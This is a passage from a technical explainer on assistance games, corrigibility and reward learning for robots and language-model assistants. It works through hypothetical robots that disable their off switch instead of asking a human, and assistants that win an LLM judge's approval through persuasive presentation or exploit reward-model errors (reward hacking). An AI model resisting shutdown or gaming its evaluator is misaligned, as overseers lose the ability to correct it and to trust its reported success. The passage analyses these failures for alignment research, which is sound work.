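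Training both players together would allow teaching to emerge. Emmons and colleagues cite an experiment by Woodward and colleagues in which neural networks learned to solve an assistance game and developed ways to share information, seek it and answer questions. But the simulated human also learns its signals during training, and a real person may not know them.

### Literal and pragmatic robots

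A designer who fixes a human model has to decide whether the modelled human is trying to teach the robot. Milli and Dragan's proof favours the literal robot, which assumes the human is not teaching, when the model may be wrong. They use a lawn to illustrate the two possible mistakes, which are treating a literal human as pedagogic and treating a pedagogic human as literal. The robot knows that walking on the pavement is always allowed, but not whether walking on the grass is. If both are allowed, a literal human takes either path half the time, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

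Suppose the robot thinks the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and sees the human take the pavement. A literal robot raises the probability that the grass is forbidden to two-thirds. A pragmatic robot becomes certain, because it assumes the human is a teacher, who would have used the grass if it were allowed. The literal robot's conclusion is too weak if the human is a teacher, but the pragmatic robot may be certain of something false if the human took the pavement for no particular reason. In the ±10 example, this kind of false certainty stopped the robot from asking.

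People who are just doing a task also match their model more consistently than people who are teaching: the literal model better described 89.7% of them, while 70% of teachers fitted the pedagogic model. Milli and Dragan warn that learning an objective from people may replace the problem of specifying the objective with the equally hard problem of specifying a model of the human. They suggest building robots that are easier to teach, which may mean simpler ones.

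In their 2026 reply, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot gives people more control, whether or not its model of them is accurate. In the lawn example, suppose the robot starts out only 25% sure that the grass is forbidden, and the human wants it to stay off. The human's clearest signal is to take the pavement, but that raises a literal robot's probability only to 40%. The literal robot still concludes that the grass is probably fine, however rational it thinks the human is, while a pragmatic robot understands at once that the grass is forbidden. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the literal robot in such cases incorrigible in the short term.

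This reply is strongest when the human can act only once. If the human takes the pavement a second time, the literal robot's probability rises to 57%. Greater responsiveness also has a drawback, because a pragmatic robot responds just as strongly to people who never meant to send a message. The reply relies on proofs and a simulated block-building task and includes no new data on how often people teach.

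Both arguments can be right, depending on how many people teach. If the robot starts at 25% and a fraction t of people are teachers, then after seeing someone take the pavement it should think the grass is forbidden with probability

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × (1 − t)/2).

This is above one half whenever more than a third of people teach. With t = 0.7 it is 69%, compared with 40% for the literal robot and 100% for the pragmatic one. A designer can get this intermediate answer by making the kind of human another part of the hidden state. The robot then has more to keep track of, but it avoids becoming certain too early. Gori and colleagues describe a similar technique, in which an assistant works out whether a user is an expert or a novice and predicts their actions accordingly.

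In Milli and Dragan's experiment, however, a mixed model of this kind was more accurate but did not help the pragmatic robot. Their small example, adapted to the kitchen, shows how better predictions can lead to worse inferences. Nine people each take one ingredient. Of the three who want soup, two take tomatoes and one takes bread. Of the six who want a sandwich, two take bread and four take cheese.

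One model matches these proportions exactly. A second incorrectly predicts that two-thirds of the sandwich-makers take bread and one-third take cheese. The observed choices are four times as likely under the first model as under the second. But bread is the only ambiguous choice. If the robot's prior gives soup and sandwiches equal probability, then when someone takes bread, the robot gives a sandwich a probability of one-half under the first model and two-thirds under the second, which happens to be the actual proportion of bread-takers who want a sandwich.

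The worse model does better here because its error cancels an error in the prior. Twice as many of these people want a sandwich as want soup, and with a prior that reflected this, the accurate model would also give two-thirds. A better human model can therefore reveal mistakes elsewhere in the system that a worse one had offset. This is a good reason to judge a human model by the assistants it produces as well as by its predictions, as Laidlaw and colleagues did.

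### Language-model assistants

Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how to train language models in this way. The user's and assistant's messages are the actions, the conversation so far is the state, and θ is a written description of a task. One language model receives this description and plays the user. At the end, another judges whether the assistant has completed the task.

Because the reward depends on the finished task, the assistant has more reason to ask what the user wants than if it were trained on ratings of single replies. For a coding assistant, θ could be a set of tests, some hidden from the user. The assistant would then be rewarded for fixing bugs that the user hadn't noticed.

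*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) also trains assistants in a similar way. A language model summarises what the user wanted in each of a set of real conversations. A simulated user who knows this goal then talks to the assistant, which sees only the conversation. The paper treats the user as the environment's transition function, as the assistance POMDP does. It warns that an assistant trained against a role-playing language model may adapt to a narrow range of conversations and do badly with real people.

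Several projects focus on when to ask a question. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), the assistant receives a query and numbers that set the penalties for its options. Before acting, it writes out the estimated reward for each option, such as asking a question, giving one answer or giving several. It is trained on the action sequences that earn the highest average reward across the query's possible meanings. The aim is a single model that asks more when the penalty for asking is low and less when it is high, like the robot in the off-switch game that stopped asking once the penalty exceeded the expected benefit.

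*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies explicit value-of-information calculations to clarification. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) infers goals from open-ended conversation.

The choice of simulated user matters here as much as it did in Minecraft. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), which trains coding assistants with a simulated programmer, repeats its experiments with a different language model in the programmer's role. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) also trains its assistant with simulated users but emphasises the effect on real people, and it criticises a study of an earlier system, UserRL, for testing only five people.

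Using a language model as the judge also means that training again rewards a measured stand-in, here the judge's approval, for completing the task. Suppose one assistant completes 80% of its tasks and the judge accepts only those. Another completes 60% but presents its work so persuasively that the judge accepts 90%. Training will favour the second assistant, even if the judge has read the full description of the task. Tests that check the finished work directly are harder to fool, but they cover only what the people who wrote them thought to test.

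Asking clarifying questions gives an assistant practice in seeking information and in reading replies as signals. Whether it also learns to defer depends on what the simulated users do when something goes wrong. If they answer questions but never tell the assistant to stop, training gives it no evidence that "stop" is related to what the user wants.

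## Settling the robot's uncertainty in a single exchange

Even with a fixed model of the human, the robot has to plan for every belief it might come to hold. It can avoid this by assuming that it will learn what the human wants one step from now. The assumption is usually false, and a robot that relies on it may keep waiting for information that never comes. In July 2026, however, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identified a class of assistance games in which the assumption holds, because the human's next action reveals the goal. The optimal policy pair for these games takes very little computation to find.

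### Planning as if the goal will soon be known

The older idea is called QMDP. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced it for POMDPs in general. For each possible θ, the planner solves an ordinary MDP in which the robot knows θ. This gives Q(s, a; θ), the value of taking action a now and acting with full knowledge afterwards. The planner then averages over the robot's belief:

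Q(b, a) = Σ b(θ) Q(s, a; θ), summing over all θ in Θ.

The robot takes the action with the highest average value. Its current uncertainty affects this choice, but the planner assumes that all partial observability disappears after a single step, as *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) explains.

According to *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011), solving the fully observed problem is enough to find the answer, and each update takes time proportional to |A||S|². Since θ never changes, a planner can solve for each goal separately, so the computation grows linearly with the number of goals. For ten steps in the two-meal kitchen, the planner computes 3 × 2 × 10 = 60 state values, while the forward search covered about 3.5 billion combinations over the same number of steps.

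The fault appears when the robot has to seek information. Suppose the vegetables are chopped, each meal has probability 0.5, and the robot can ask which one the human wants at a penalty of 1. Cooking at once is worth 5, and asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. Waiting is useless because the human won't volunteer the answer. QMDP still values waiting at 9, because it assumes that whatever the robot does now, it will know the meal by the next step. The robot therefore waits, learns nothing, and makes the same choice at every step, so it never cooks.

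QMDP makes the same mistake with the off switch. In the ±10 example with p = 0.9 and a human who errs 5% of the time, acting is worth 8 and asking is worth 8.5. QMDP gets both numbers right, so with only those options the robot asks. If the robot can also disable the switch and think for a moment before deciding, QMDP values that option at 9, because it assumes the robot will know by then whether the action is good. The robot therefore disables the switch instead of asking a human who might err, even though this is worth at most 8 if no information arrives.

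### Steering a robot arm

QMDP works well where people supply information constantly without being asked. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) used it for shared control, in which a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot adds movements of its own. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) applied it to spearing food with a fork. Under the usual method, the robot waited to help until it was confident of one goal. When it was uncertain only about which bite the person wanted, this took 29 seconds on average, and the robot helped only 31% of the time. The QMDP robot could start immediately by turning the fork the right way and moving towards all the bites together.

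The robot never tries to gather information, and Javdani and colleagues think this suits the task. To learn more, the arm would have to push the person towards a spot where different goals call for different joystick movements, which would probably be annoying. They also had the robot infer the goal only from the joystick. If it had counted the arm's whole movement as evidence, its own help towards one bite would have made it more confident that the person wanted that bite.

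Ten people picked up objects faster and used the joystick less with the QMDP robot than with the older method. But they felt less in control, and one disliked the feeling that the robot had "a mind of its own". In the harder feeding task, people preferred the QMDP robot.

Other planners restore some of the missing foresight. In *POMCoP*, Macindoe, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez built cooperative-game sidekicks that plan over beliefs and can choose actions that reveal what the human ally intends. *Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning* (2025) still uses QMDP but adds a few steps of exploratory look-ahead.

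### A ceiling on what a literal robot can learn

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac extend QMDP to two players. At each step the human acts first and the robot replies, and the planner computes the value of each pair of actions as if both players will know θ from the next step on. The method therefore depends on how much the robot can learn from one human action.

In their example, a human and a robot take turns adding blocks to a four-block shape from the game Tetris. The human's first block doesn't show which shape the human wants, because every shape starts with a block on the table. The robot puts the second block on top of it, which fits both shapes the human might want. The wide shape now needs two more blocks at the sides. The tall one, an L, needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The human places the third block and the robot places the last. Each correct block earns 1 point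 and each incorrect one loses 1.

Let b be the robot's probability that the human wants the wide shape. A literal robot expects a lone expert, who always places the third block at the side for the wide shape and does so half the time for the tall one. After a side block, Bayes' rule gives

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

From b = 0.2 this is only 1/3, so the robot still thinks the tall shape is likelier, puts the last block on top and completes the L. If the human puts the third block on top instead, the robot becomes certain of the tall shape and puts the last block at the side, which also completes the L. So a human who wants the wide shape can't get it when b is below 1/3.

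Assuming a more rational human doesn't help, because someone who wants the tall shape has two equally good moves and the chance of a side block stays at one half. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. The lawn example also has one, since one step on the pavement could raise the literal robot's probability from 25% to only 40%.

More generally, suppose a perfectly rational lone expert has k equally good actions for the true goal and m for its one rival, and the observed action is good for both. The literal robot's belief in the true goal is then

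m b / (m b + k(1 − b)).

If ten first actions were equally good for the rival goal and only one were good for the true goal, the robot's belief in the true goal could rise from b = 0.2 to at most 71%, and the robot would make the right choice. If exactly the same actions are good for both goals, the robot learns nothing about which goal is true.

### One round of teaching

The robot can fix this by reasoning one round further. It models a pedagogic human, who models a literal robot, which models a lone expert. The literal robot in this chain is Boltzmann-rational, so it sometimes chooses the worse reply.

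Take b = 0.2 and β = 1 for the imagined robot. After a side block it gives the wide shape a probability of 1/3, so a side reply looks worth 0.67 and a top reply 1.33. It replies at the side 34% of the time. After a top block it is sure of the tall shape, and it mistakenly replies on top 12% of the time. The pedagogic human can therefore expect:

| | Place at the side | Place on top |
|---|---|---|
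| Human wants the wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Human wants the tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

The best move is now different for each goal. A lone expert who wanted the tall shape had no reason to prefer either move, but a pedagogic human prefers to place the block on top because a side block makes the imagined robot more likely to complete the wrong shape. The real, pragmatic robot expects a pedagogic human, so when it sees a side block, it infers the wide shape and completes it. As the human's assumed rationality grows, the robot's belief in the right shape tends to 1 from any initial belief strictly between 0 and 1.

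The result depends on the imagined robot's mistakes. A literal robot that never erred would complete the L after either move. A human who wanted the wide shape would then earn 0 with either move, and one who wanted the tall shape would earn 2 with either, so neither would have a reason to signal.

This method is also one way to choose among several possible codes. It starts from what a lone expert would do and uses teaching only to break ties. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare the result to a Schelling focal point, a solution that people choose because it stands out, such as noon for a meeting with no agreed time.

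### When one round is enough

One round of this reasoning doesn't produce an optimal pair in every game. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that it does in games they call *action-separable*. A game is action-separable at a given state and belief if it meets two conditions:

1. No human action is a best choice for two different goals, where "best" means best for the pedagogic human.
2. Signalling is free. If the human takes a best action for θ and the robot then replies as well as possible, the pair earns the oracle value, which is what it could earn if the robot had known θ from the start.

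Under the first condition, the human's action identifies θ, so a pragmatic robot becomes certain and acts from then on as if it had always known θ. Under the second, the pair of policies then achieves the oracle value for every θ. No pair can do better, so this one is optimal. Neither player can gain by changing policy alone, because the resulting pair could not exceed the oracle value either. QMDP's assumption that uncertainty disappears after one step is exactly true here.

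The block game meets both conditions once two blocks are in place. The human signals by placing blocks they need to place anyway, and the human and robot earn the maximum of 2 for either shape.

The algorithm, called Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response, tests the conditions directly:

1. For each goal, find the lone expert's best actions.
2. For each human action, work out the literal robot's belief and how often it would choose each reply.
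3. For each goal, find the human actions that earn the most given those replies.
4. Stop and report failure if two goals share a best action, or if any best action makes the oracle value unreachable.
5. Otherwise, return a table that matches each goal to its signals. The robot looks up the human's action in the table and makes the best reply for that goal.

The running time is O(|Θ||Aᴴ||Aᴿ|), so it grows at most in proportion to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. With three meals and three actions per player, that product is 27. The running time excludes computing the oracle values, which requires solving an MDP for each goal, as in QMDP. By contrast, the pragmatic–pedagogic equilibrium that Fisac and colleagues computed over many steps required consistent choices and inferences at every belief on a grid.

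### What separability demands

Each goal needs at least one human action that signals only that goal, so there can be no more goals than actions. If the human can take rice, take bread or do nothing, the method can handle at most three meals. The Minecraft assistant's game has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so the human would need at least that many actions.

Several exchanges could distinguish more goals, since ten choices between two actions can label 1,024 of them. But the human's first choice would then have to stand for many goals at once, which breaks the first condition. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this case split leverage and leave it to future work.

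The requirement that signaling not reduce the reward also rules out some easy games. Suppose the robot cooks as soon as the human has taken rice or bread. Rice is worth 3 and bread 1 to someone who wants curry, while rice is worth 2 and bread 1 to someone who wants soup. The best code is rice for curry and bread for soup. The soup-lover gives up 1 to get the right dinner, and the pair averages 12, compared with 12.5 if the robot already knew the meal. The algorithm finds this code in its third step but rejects it in the fourth, because the soup-lover's total of 11 is below the oracle value of 12. Rejection shows only that the theorem doesn't apply, so the code may still be optimal.

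The lone expert must also have some reason to act differently for different goals. In the example where pressing the red or blue button carries no penalty, a lone expert is indifferent between the buttons whatever object they want. The literal robot therefore learns nothing from either button, so the pedagogic human is indifferent too, and the algorithm fails even though two perfect codes exist.

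These restrictions allow the algorithm to be fast even though Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that the one-step game is NP-hard. Their proof relies on coverage games, where the hard part is deciding which goals should share a signal when there are too few signals for each goal to have its own. In an action-separable game no goals share signals, so this problem doesn't arise. Given a hard coverage game, the algorithm quickly reports failure. Separability is also stricter than a single exchange requires, since the exchange is easy even with thousands of goals if the human has a free signal for each of the robot's actions.

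### How rational the human has to be

The pragmatic robot approaches certainty only as the human approaches perfect rationality. With b = 0.2 and the rewards in the table above, a side block moves the robot's belief in the wide shape to 31% if the pedagogic human has β = 1, to 71% if β = 5 and to 95% if β = 10. The figure for β = 1 is slightly below the literal robot's maximum of 33%.

The imagined robot's errors also matter. If its β is 10 instead of 1, it almost never replies at the side, and the human who wants the wide shape gains only about 0.0025 by signalling. A perfectly rational human would still signal every time. But such a small gain would barely affect the choice of a human with β = 10, so the robot's belief would rise only from 20% to 20.4%. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac find that when b starts below 1/3, the human's rationality has to grow exponentially to compensate as the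 imagined robot becomes more reliable. If the imagined robot is nearly random, its replies hardly depend on what it sees, so the human who wants the tall shape again has little reason to signal.

The algorithm leaves this doubt out of the robot's beliefs because it uses the limiting policies, in which every signal is conclusive. If real people choose the intended signal 95% of the time, the robot should assign the wide shape a probability of 83% after a side block, but it assigns 100%.

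People who don't teach at all are a larger problem. If 20% of people want the wide shape, the average rewards in the block game are:

| | Human teaches | Human acts as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The pragmatic robot does better if more than half of people teach. With the proportions Milli and Dragan found, it would average 1.76 with people asked to teach (70% of whom do) and 1.28 with people just doing a task (about 10% of whom teach). Even the first figure may be too high, because this mix of teachers and non-teachers explained only part of the pragmatic robot's poor results with real people.

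The averages don't show who benefits from the pragmatic robot. Someone who wants the wide shape always gets it from this robot, whether or not they meant to teach, but never from the literal one. People who want the common shape do worse if they place a side block without meaning anything by it. A designer might accept a lower average to get a robot that no longer ignores people with unusual wishes.

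Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method only in simulation. A study with people could show whether they choose the predicted signals and whether they feel in control. Javdani and colleagues found that getting things done faster doesn't always make people feel in control.

### Steering a robot and switching it off

*One Step to Alignment* (Lazarski, 2026), the undergraduate thesis behind this work, calls the resulting robot "corrigible by design". Here "corrigible" means that the human can convey and achieve any goal in Θ by acting, whatever the robot believed at the start. The literal robot with b = 0.2 is not corrigible in this sense.

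This differs from accepting shutdown, which is what *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* means by corrigibility. Nayebi treats keeping the switch accessible as a separate value that the robot must protect. The block game has no switch. People can stop a literal robot that has a working off switch, but they can't steer it to the wide shape. A pragmatic robot might build whatever people signal and still resist being turned off.

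Steering is also limited to the goals in Θ. If the human wants to stop building and neither goal allows for that, the human can't communicate this by placing a block. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's analysis excludes strange moves, such as placing a block far from the others. They expect a robot that saw such a move to lose confidence and do nothing, but this caution would have to come from another part of the robot's design.

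Adding "stop" to the list of goals may not be enough. If the human can say "go" or "stop" before the robot takes the ±10 action, and neither word has any effect of its own, a lone expert has no reason to prefer either word. The method therefore can't give them meanings, just as with the red and blue buttons, and the designer would have to specify separately what "stop" means.

Of the four incentives, the method is best at reading human actions as signals, because the robot can infer a goal from a choice that would reveal very little to a literal robot. The robot still serves the true reward rather than a measured stand-in. But it has no incentive to seek information, because it expects to have all the information it needs after one step. That does no harm in an action-separable game, but in any other game a robot that kept planning this way would share QMDP's flaw and might never ask a useful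 question.

The incentive to defer is the weakest of the incentives this version keeps. The robot has reason to watch the human act, because its reply depends on what it sees. Afterwards it is certain, and it has no positive incentive to ask whether it understood. If the human placed the block by mistake, a second signal can't correct the robot's belief, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero. A designer could limit the damage by using a finite β when the robot updates its belief, which would leave some doubt after each signal. The robot would then have to plan for that doubt, and one exchange would no longer be guaranteed to be enough.

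## Learning the reward first and acting on it afterwards

In most of the versions so far, the robot learns what the human wants while it works. Developers of AI assistants usually estimate a reward function from data about people first, then train a system to maximise it. Separating the two steps removes nearly all the computation needed to plan under uncertainty. How many of the four incentives remain depends on what the system does with the remaining uncertainty about the estimate.

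### From human data to a fixed reward

A robot can estimate the reward from demonstrations, using inverse reinforcement learning, or from people's corrections or comparisons. The state of a room can also be evidence of what people want. On the podcast TalkRL, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives the example of a robot that finds an unbroken vase on a table. If the robot knows that vases break easily and can't be mended, it can infer that someone has been taking care not to break this one. The method assumes that people's behaviour shows what they value, so Shah points out that a robot using it might conclude from aid budgets that rich countries care only a little about hunger abroad.

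The most common arrangement for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of replies to the same conversation and pick the better one.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a neural network that gives each reply a score r. They usually assume that people prefer reply A to reply B with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), which is the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 and two options. If people prefer A 73% of the time, the fitted scores differ by 1.
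3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant to produce replies with high scores.

With a fixed reward, the planning problem is an ordinary MDP. For ten steps in the three-state kitchen, a planner computes 30 values, whereas a forward search over beliefs considered about 3.5 billion combinations.

### Why the average reward is enough once learning stops

In their 2016 CIRL proposal, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a theorem that justifies this shortcut in one situation. In a deployment phase, when learning is over and the robot acts alone, it does best by maximising reward for the mean θ under its belief.

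The proof rests on the fact that an average of sums is a sum of averages. During deployment, nothing the robot sees depends on θ, so its path through the world can't depend on θ either. For any policy, the expected reward over both θ and chance events is therefore

E[ Σ γᵗ R̄(sₜ, aₜ) ], where R̄(s, a) = Σ b(θ) R(s, a; θ).

The robot can replace its belief b with the single reward function R̄ and solve an MDP. In the office supplies example, after seeing two staples, the robot did this by acting as if θ were equal to its mean, ¼.

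Averaging θ works there because the reward is linear in θ. When it isn't linear, the robot has to average the rewards instead. If a guest wants either no chilli or four spoonfuls, and any other amount ruins the dish, the mean θ is two spoonfuls, which would ruin it. The mean reward function correctly gives two spoonfuls a value of zero.

The theorem no longer applies if the robot can still learn something. In an example from Shah, a robot is to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry. Suppose these are equally likely, the right pie is worth 9, a wrong one is worth 0, and asking Alice a question subtracts 1. The average reward for each pie is 3. The best plan is to make the crust, which is the same for all three pies, wait for Alice to come home, ask her, and add the filling she wants, which earns 8.

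A robot that maximises the average reward would value that plan at 2, because its fixed reward function still values every pie at 3 after Alice has answered, and asking loses 1. So it bakes a pie at random and earns 3 on average. Its initial belief and the average were both correct, but it averaged too early, before the last useful piece of evidence had arrived.

### Behaviour that needs a single plan

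Shah and colleagues compared the two arrangements in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). In what they call reward learning, one module estimates what the human wants and passes the estimate, which may be a probability distribution, to a second module that acts on it. In assistance, a single planner does both. On TalkRL, Shah describes three kinds of behaviour that need the single planner.

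The pie is an example of the first, a plan whose later steps depend on an answer the robot doesn't have yet. Making the crust is an ordinary action and asking Alice is a way of learning, and neither module alone can combine them in one plan.

A learning module that is separate from the acting module also can't tell which questions matter. If a household robot's learning module is built only to improve its estimate of θ, it might reasonably ask when Alice likes to eat dinner, what colour she would paint the house, and where she would want to hide if aliens from Mars landed, since every answer would tell it something about her reward function. To know that the last question can wait, the robot has to predict which situations it will face, and the acting module makes that prediction.

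The third is learning from someone while helping them. A robot loading the dishwasher sees Alice collecting ingredients for a pie and gets out the mixing bowl and egg beater. Under reward learning, it would first watch her do all the baking and could help only the next time.

Shah and colleagues also show that the two arrangements are the same when all the communication comes before all the action. Reward learning is thus an assistance game with two separate phases, which is the structure the 2016 theorem assumes. People often suggest alternating between the modules, for example ten steps of learning followed by ten of acting, but Shah says this doesn't work either. In the pie example, the acting module assigns each of the three pies a value of 3 and gains nothing by waiting, so it finishes one at random during its first ten steps. The learning module then asks Alice about the filling after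 the pie is already in the oven.

There is a cheap remedy if the robot knows when the answer will come. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) studies "delayed specification" games, in which the agent learns the true reward function at some time t and can learn nothing about it before then. The best objective trades off the expected reward against the agent's ability to optimise a range of possible reward functions later. Before t, the robot maximises

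E[ Σ γⁱ R̄(sᵢ) + γᵗ Σ b(θ) V_θ(sₜ) ],

where the first sum runs over the steps before t and V_θ(sₜ) is the most the robot could still earn from state sₜ if the human wants θ. Ignoring discounting, a bare crust is worth 9 under this objective and a finished apple pie is worth 3, so the robot makes the crust and waits. The computation takes one MDP for each θ and one more for the period before t. It resembles QMDP, except that here the uncertainty really does disappear on schedule. The robot still has no reason to ask anything, because by assumption it can't bring the answer forward.

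### One estimated reward

Standard RLHF keeps a single score for each reply. This version takes the least compute to run, but optimisation favours high-scoring replies even when the scores come from errors in the reward model.

Suppose the model scores ordinary replies correctly, and their true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One reply in 1,000 contains a persuasive falsehood that the model scores at 10, although its true value is −5. If the assistant generates several replies and picks the one with the highest score, the results are:

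| Replies to choose from | Chance that a false one is among them | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −2.0 |

A moderate search helps, but a thorough one makes the assistant do worse than if it picked a reply at random. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) calls reward hacking a chief concern in AI alignment.

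An assistant trained this way pursues a measured stand-in for what the person wants, so it loses the fourth incentive entirely. It also has no uncertainty about its reward that a person could resolve, so it has no reason of its own to defer or seek information. It may still do both out of habit. Shah distinguishes how developers train a system from how the system behaves afterwards, and says human feedback can train either kind of behaviour. If raters prefer assistants that stop when told to and ask when a request is unclear, the assistant can learn to do both. It can also treat a user's words as evidence of what the user wants, because the reward model scores each reply in the context of the conversation.

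*AssistanceZero* argues that training for highly rated single replies discourages clarifying questions and hedged answers. It points out that the conversations raters usually compare differ only in the assistant's last message. A rater who sees only that message is comparing an attempt at the task with a question that makes no progress on it. The question might help later, but the rater would have to imagine the rest of the conversation to score it properly.

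### A distribution used for caution

A reward function that a designer writes by hand is also human data, and it may be wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat the written function, called a proxy, as evidence of what the designer wants. How useful this evidence is depends on the situations the designer had in mind.

In one example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward function for a robot that must reach a target. She expects the robot to encounter only dirt paths and grass, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and for staying off the grass. The robot later comes across lava, which Alice never considered. If it follows her function literally, it may drive straight into the lava.

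The method assumes that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy that produces good behaviour, by the designer's own true standards, in the training environment. Let the reward for a path be θ·φ, where φ records how much of each kind of terrain the path covers and θ gives the value of each kind. Write φ̃ for the average record of a robot that follows the proxy θ̃ in the training environment. Then

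P(θ̃ | θ) = exp(β θ·φ̃) / Z(θ),

where β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions, and Z(θ) adds up the same exponential for every proxy the designer could have written. Bayes' rule turns this into a belief about θ.

There was no lava in training, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero for every possible proxy. The value of lava therefore drops out of the formula, and the robot's belief about it does not change from the prior. Alice's function is strong evidence about grass but no evidence about lava, whatever number it assigns to lava.

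Z(θ) is the hardest part to compute, because finding each proxy's φ̃ requires solving a planning problem. The researchers tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of proxies. The other replaces Z(θ) with the corresponding quantity from maximum-entropy IRL, as if the robot had watched β demonstrations of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training. With either approximation, the robot can do this computation before it starts the task. The researchers still identify planning during inference as the bottleneck for more complex environments.

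The robot then has to act on its belief about the reward, and if it simply maximised the average reward, it would ignore its uncertainty. Suppose the direct route to the target takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, while the way round takes six steps. Each step reduces the reward by 1. The robot thinks the lava square is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. The last row of the table shows what would happen if the robot could ask Alice about lava and asking reduced the reward by 1.

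| | Lava is −10 | Lava is 0 | Lava is +10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go through | −14 | −4 | +6 | −4 |
| Go round | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Ask, then choose | −7 | −5 | +5 | −2.3 |

A robot that maximises its average reward over its belief and can't ask questions drives through the lava, as it would if it were certain that lava was worth 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot maximise its reward under the worst θ in a sample from its belief, which makes it go round the lava. Shah mentions a milder rule, maximising the fifth percentile of the reward.

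Worst-case planning needs a point of comparison, because adding a constant to every reward for one θ can change which θ is worst. If each route in the table is scored by how much better it is than going through, going through scores 0 in every column and going round scores +8, −2 and −12. The worst case is then −12 for going round and 0 for going through, so the same cautious robot with the same belief drives into the lava. In the researchers' tests, the best point of comparison was the robot's average experience in training, which contained no lava.

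Choosing the worst θ separately at each step also helped. One sampled θ can then give lava a low reward while another does the same for some other dangerous terrain. If the robot has to pick one θ for the whole route, a single sample must give everything dangerous a low reward. Choosing at each step also keeps the computation for planning low, because taking the lowest reward at each square gives a fixed reward function and the robot can solve an ordinary MDP.

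The researchers tested the method on small maps with 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a sensor reading for each kind of terrain, including lava. In a harder version, it saw only 50 numbers per square and was not told that lava existed. The robot that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than one that took the proxy literally. It also entered lava less often in a test of reward hacking, where two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about lava. In that test, it headed for a target that both sensors recognised. All the methods did worse when the proxy relied on a classifier trained on dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

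These maps suited a cautious robot because it could usually find a route like those it had seen in training. Elsewhere, caution could make it miss rewards. The researchers point out that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava, and in the table it gives up the chance of +6. Their method also requires a prior that includes something close to the true reward function.

With language models, developers can get a similar effect by training an ensemble of reward models and scoring each reply by the lowest of their scores, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Five models need about five times the computation of one, which is still far less than planning over beliefs. How much this helps depends on why the models are wrong. Suppose each of the five overrates one reply in 1,000. If their errors are independent, all five overrate only one reply in 10¹⁵,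 and the collapse in the earlier table disappears. But disagreement between the models reveals only gaps in the data, not errors in it. If the raters believed the persuasive falsehoods, all five models learn the same mistake and agree about it.

Caution therefore restores part of the fourth incentive, because the robot no longer treats the measured reward as the true one, but it doesn't restore deference. In the ±10 example with a human who errs 5% of the time, the worst case is −10 for acting, −0.5 for asking and 0 for switching off. The cautious robot is safe but makes no use of what the person knows, because it switches itself off without asking, even when it is 90% sure that the action is good and asking would earn 8.5 on average.

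It also does not look for information, although asking is the best option on average in the lava table. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be "key to addressing misspecified objectives". *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on the same model of the designer and assumes only that the robot can do approximate Bayesian inference over the possible true rewards.

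### A distribution that stays open to evidence

A robot can also keep updating its belief while it works. After each human action, it applies Bayes' rule, recomputes the average reward, and plans as if that average were final. In the two-meal kitchen, replanning at each of ten steps requires computing 165 values in total. The updates need further computation, because the robot has to know how likely each human action would be for every θ.

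Unlike the cautious robot, this robot reads human actions as signals during use. If Alice shouts as the robot approaches the lava, it can turn back. In the ±10 example, a robot that is 90% sure its action is good becomes only 32% sure when the human says stop. The average reward for acting is then −3.6, so the robot stops.

Yet the same robot has a reason to disable the switch beforehand. It expects the human to press the switch 14% of the time. Because it plans with a fixed average reward of 8, it values leaving the switch alone at 0.86 × 8, or about 6.9, and disabling it at 8. The true value of leaving the switch alone is 8.5. The robot would learn from a press, but it plans as if a press would only lose it the reward. This is the same error as treating the human's decisions as noise, and the robot makes it even though its model of the human is correct.

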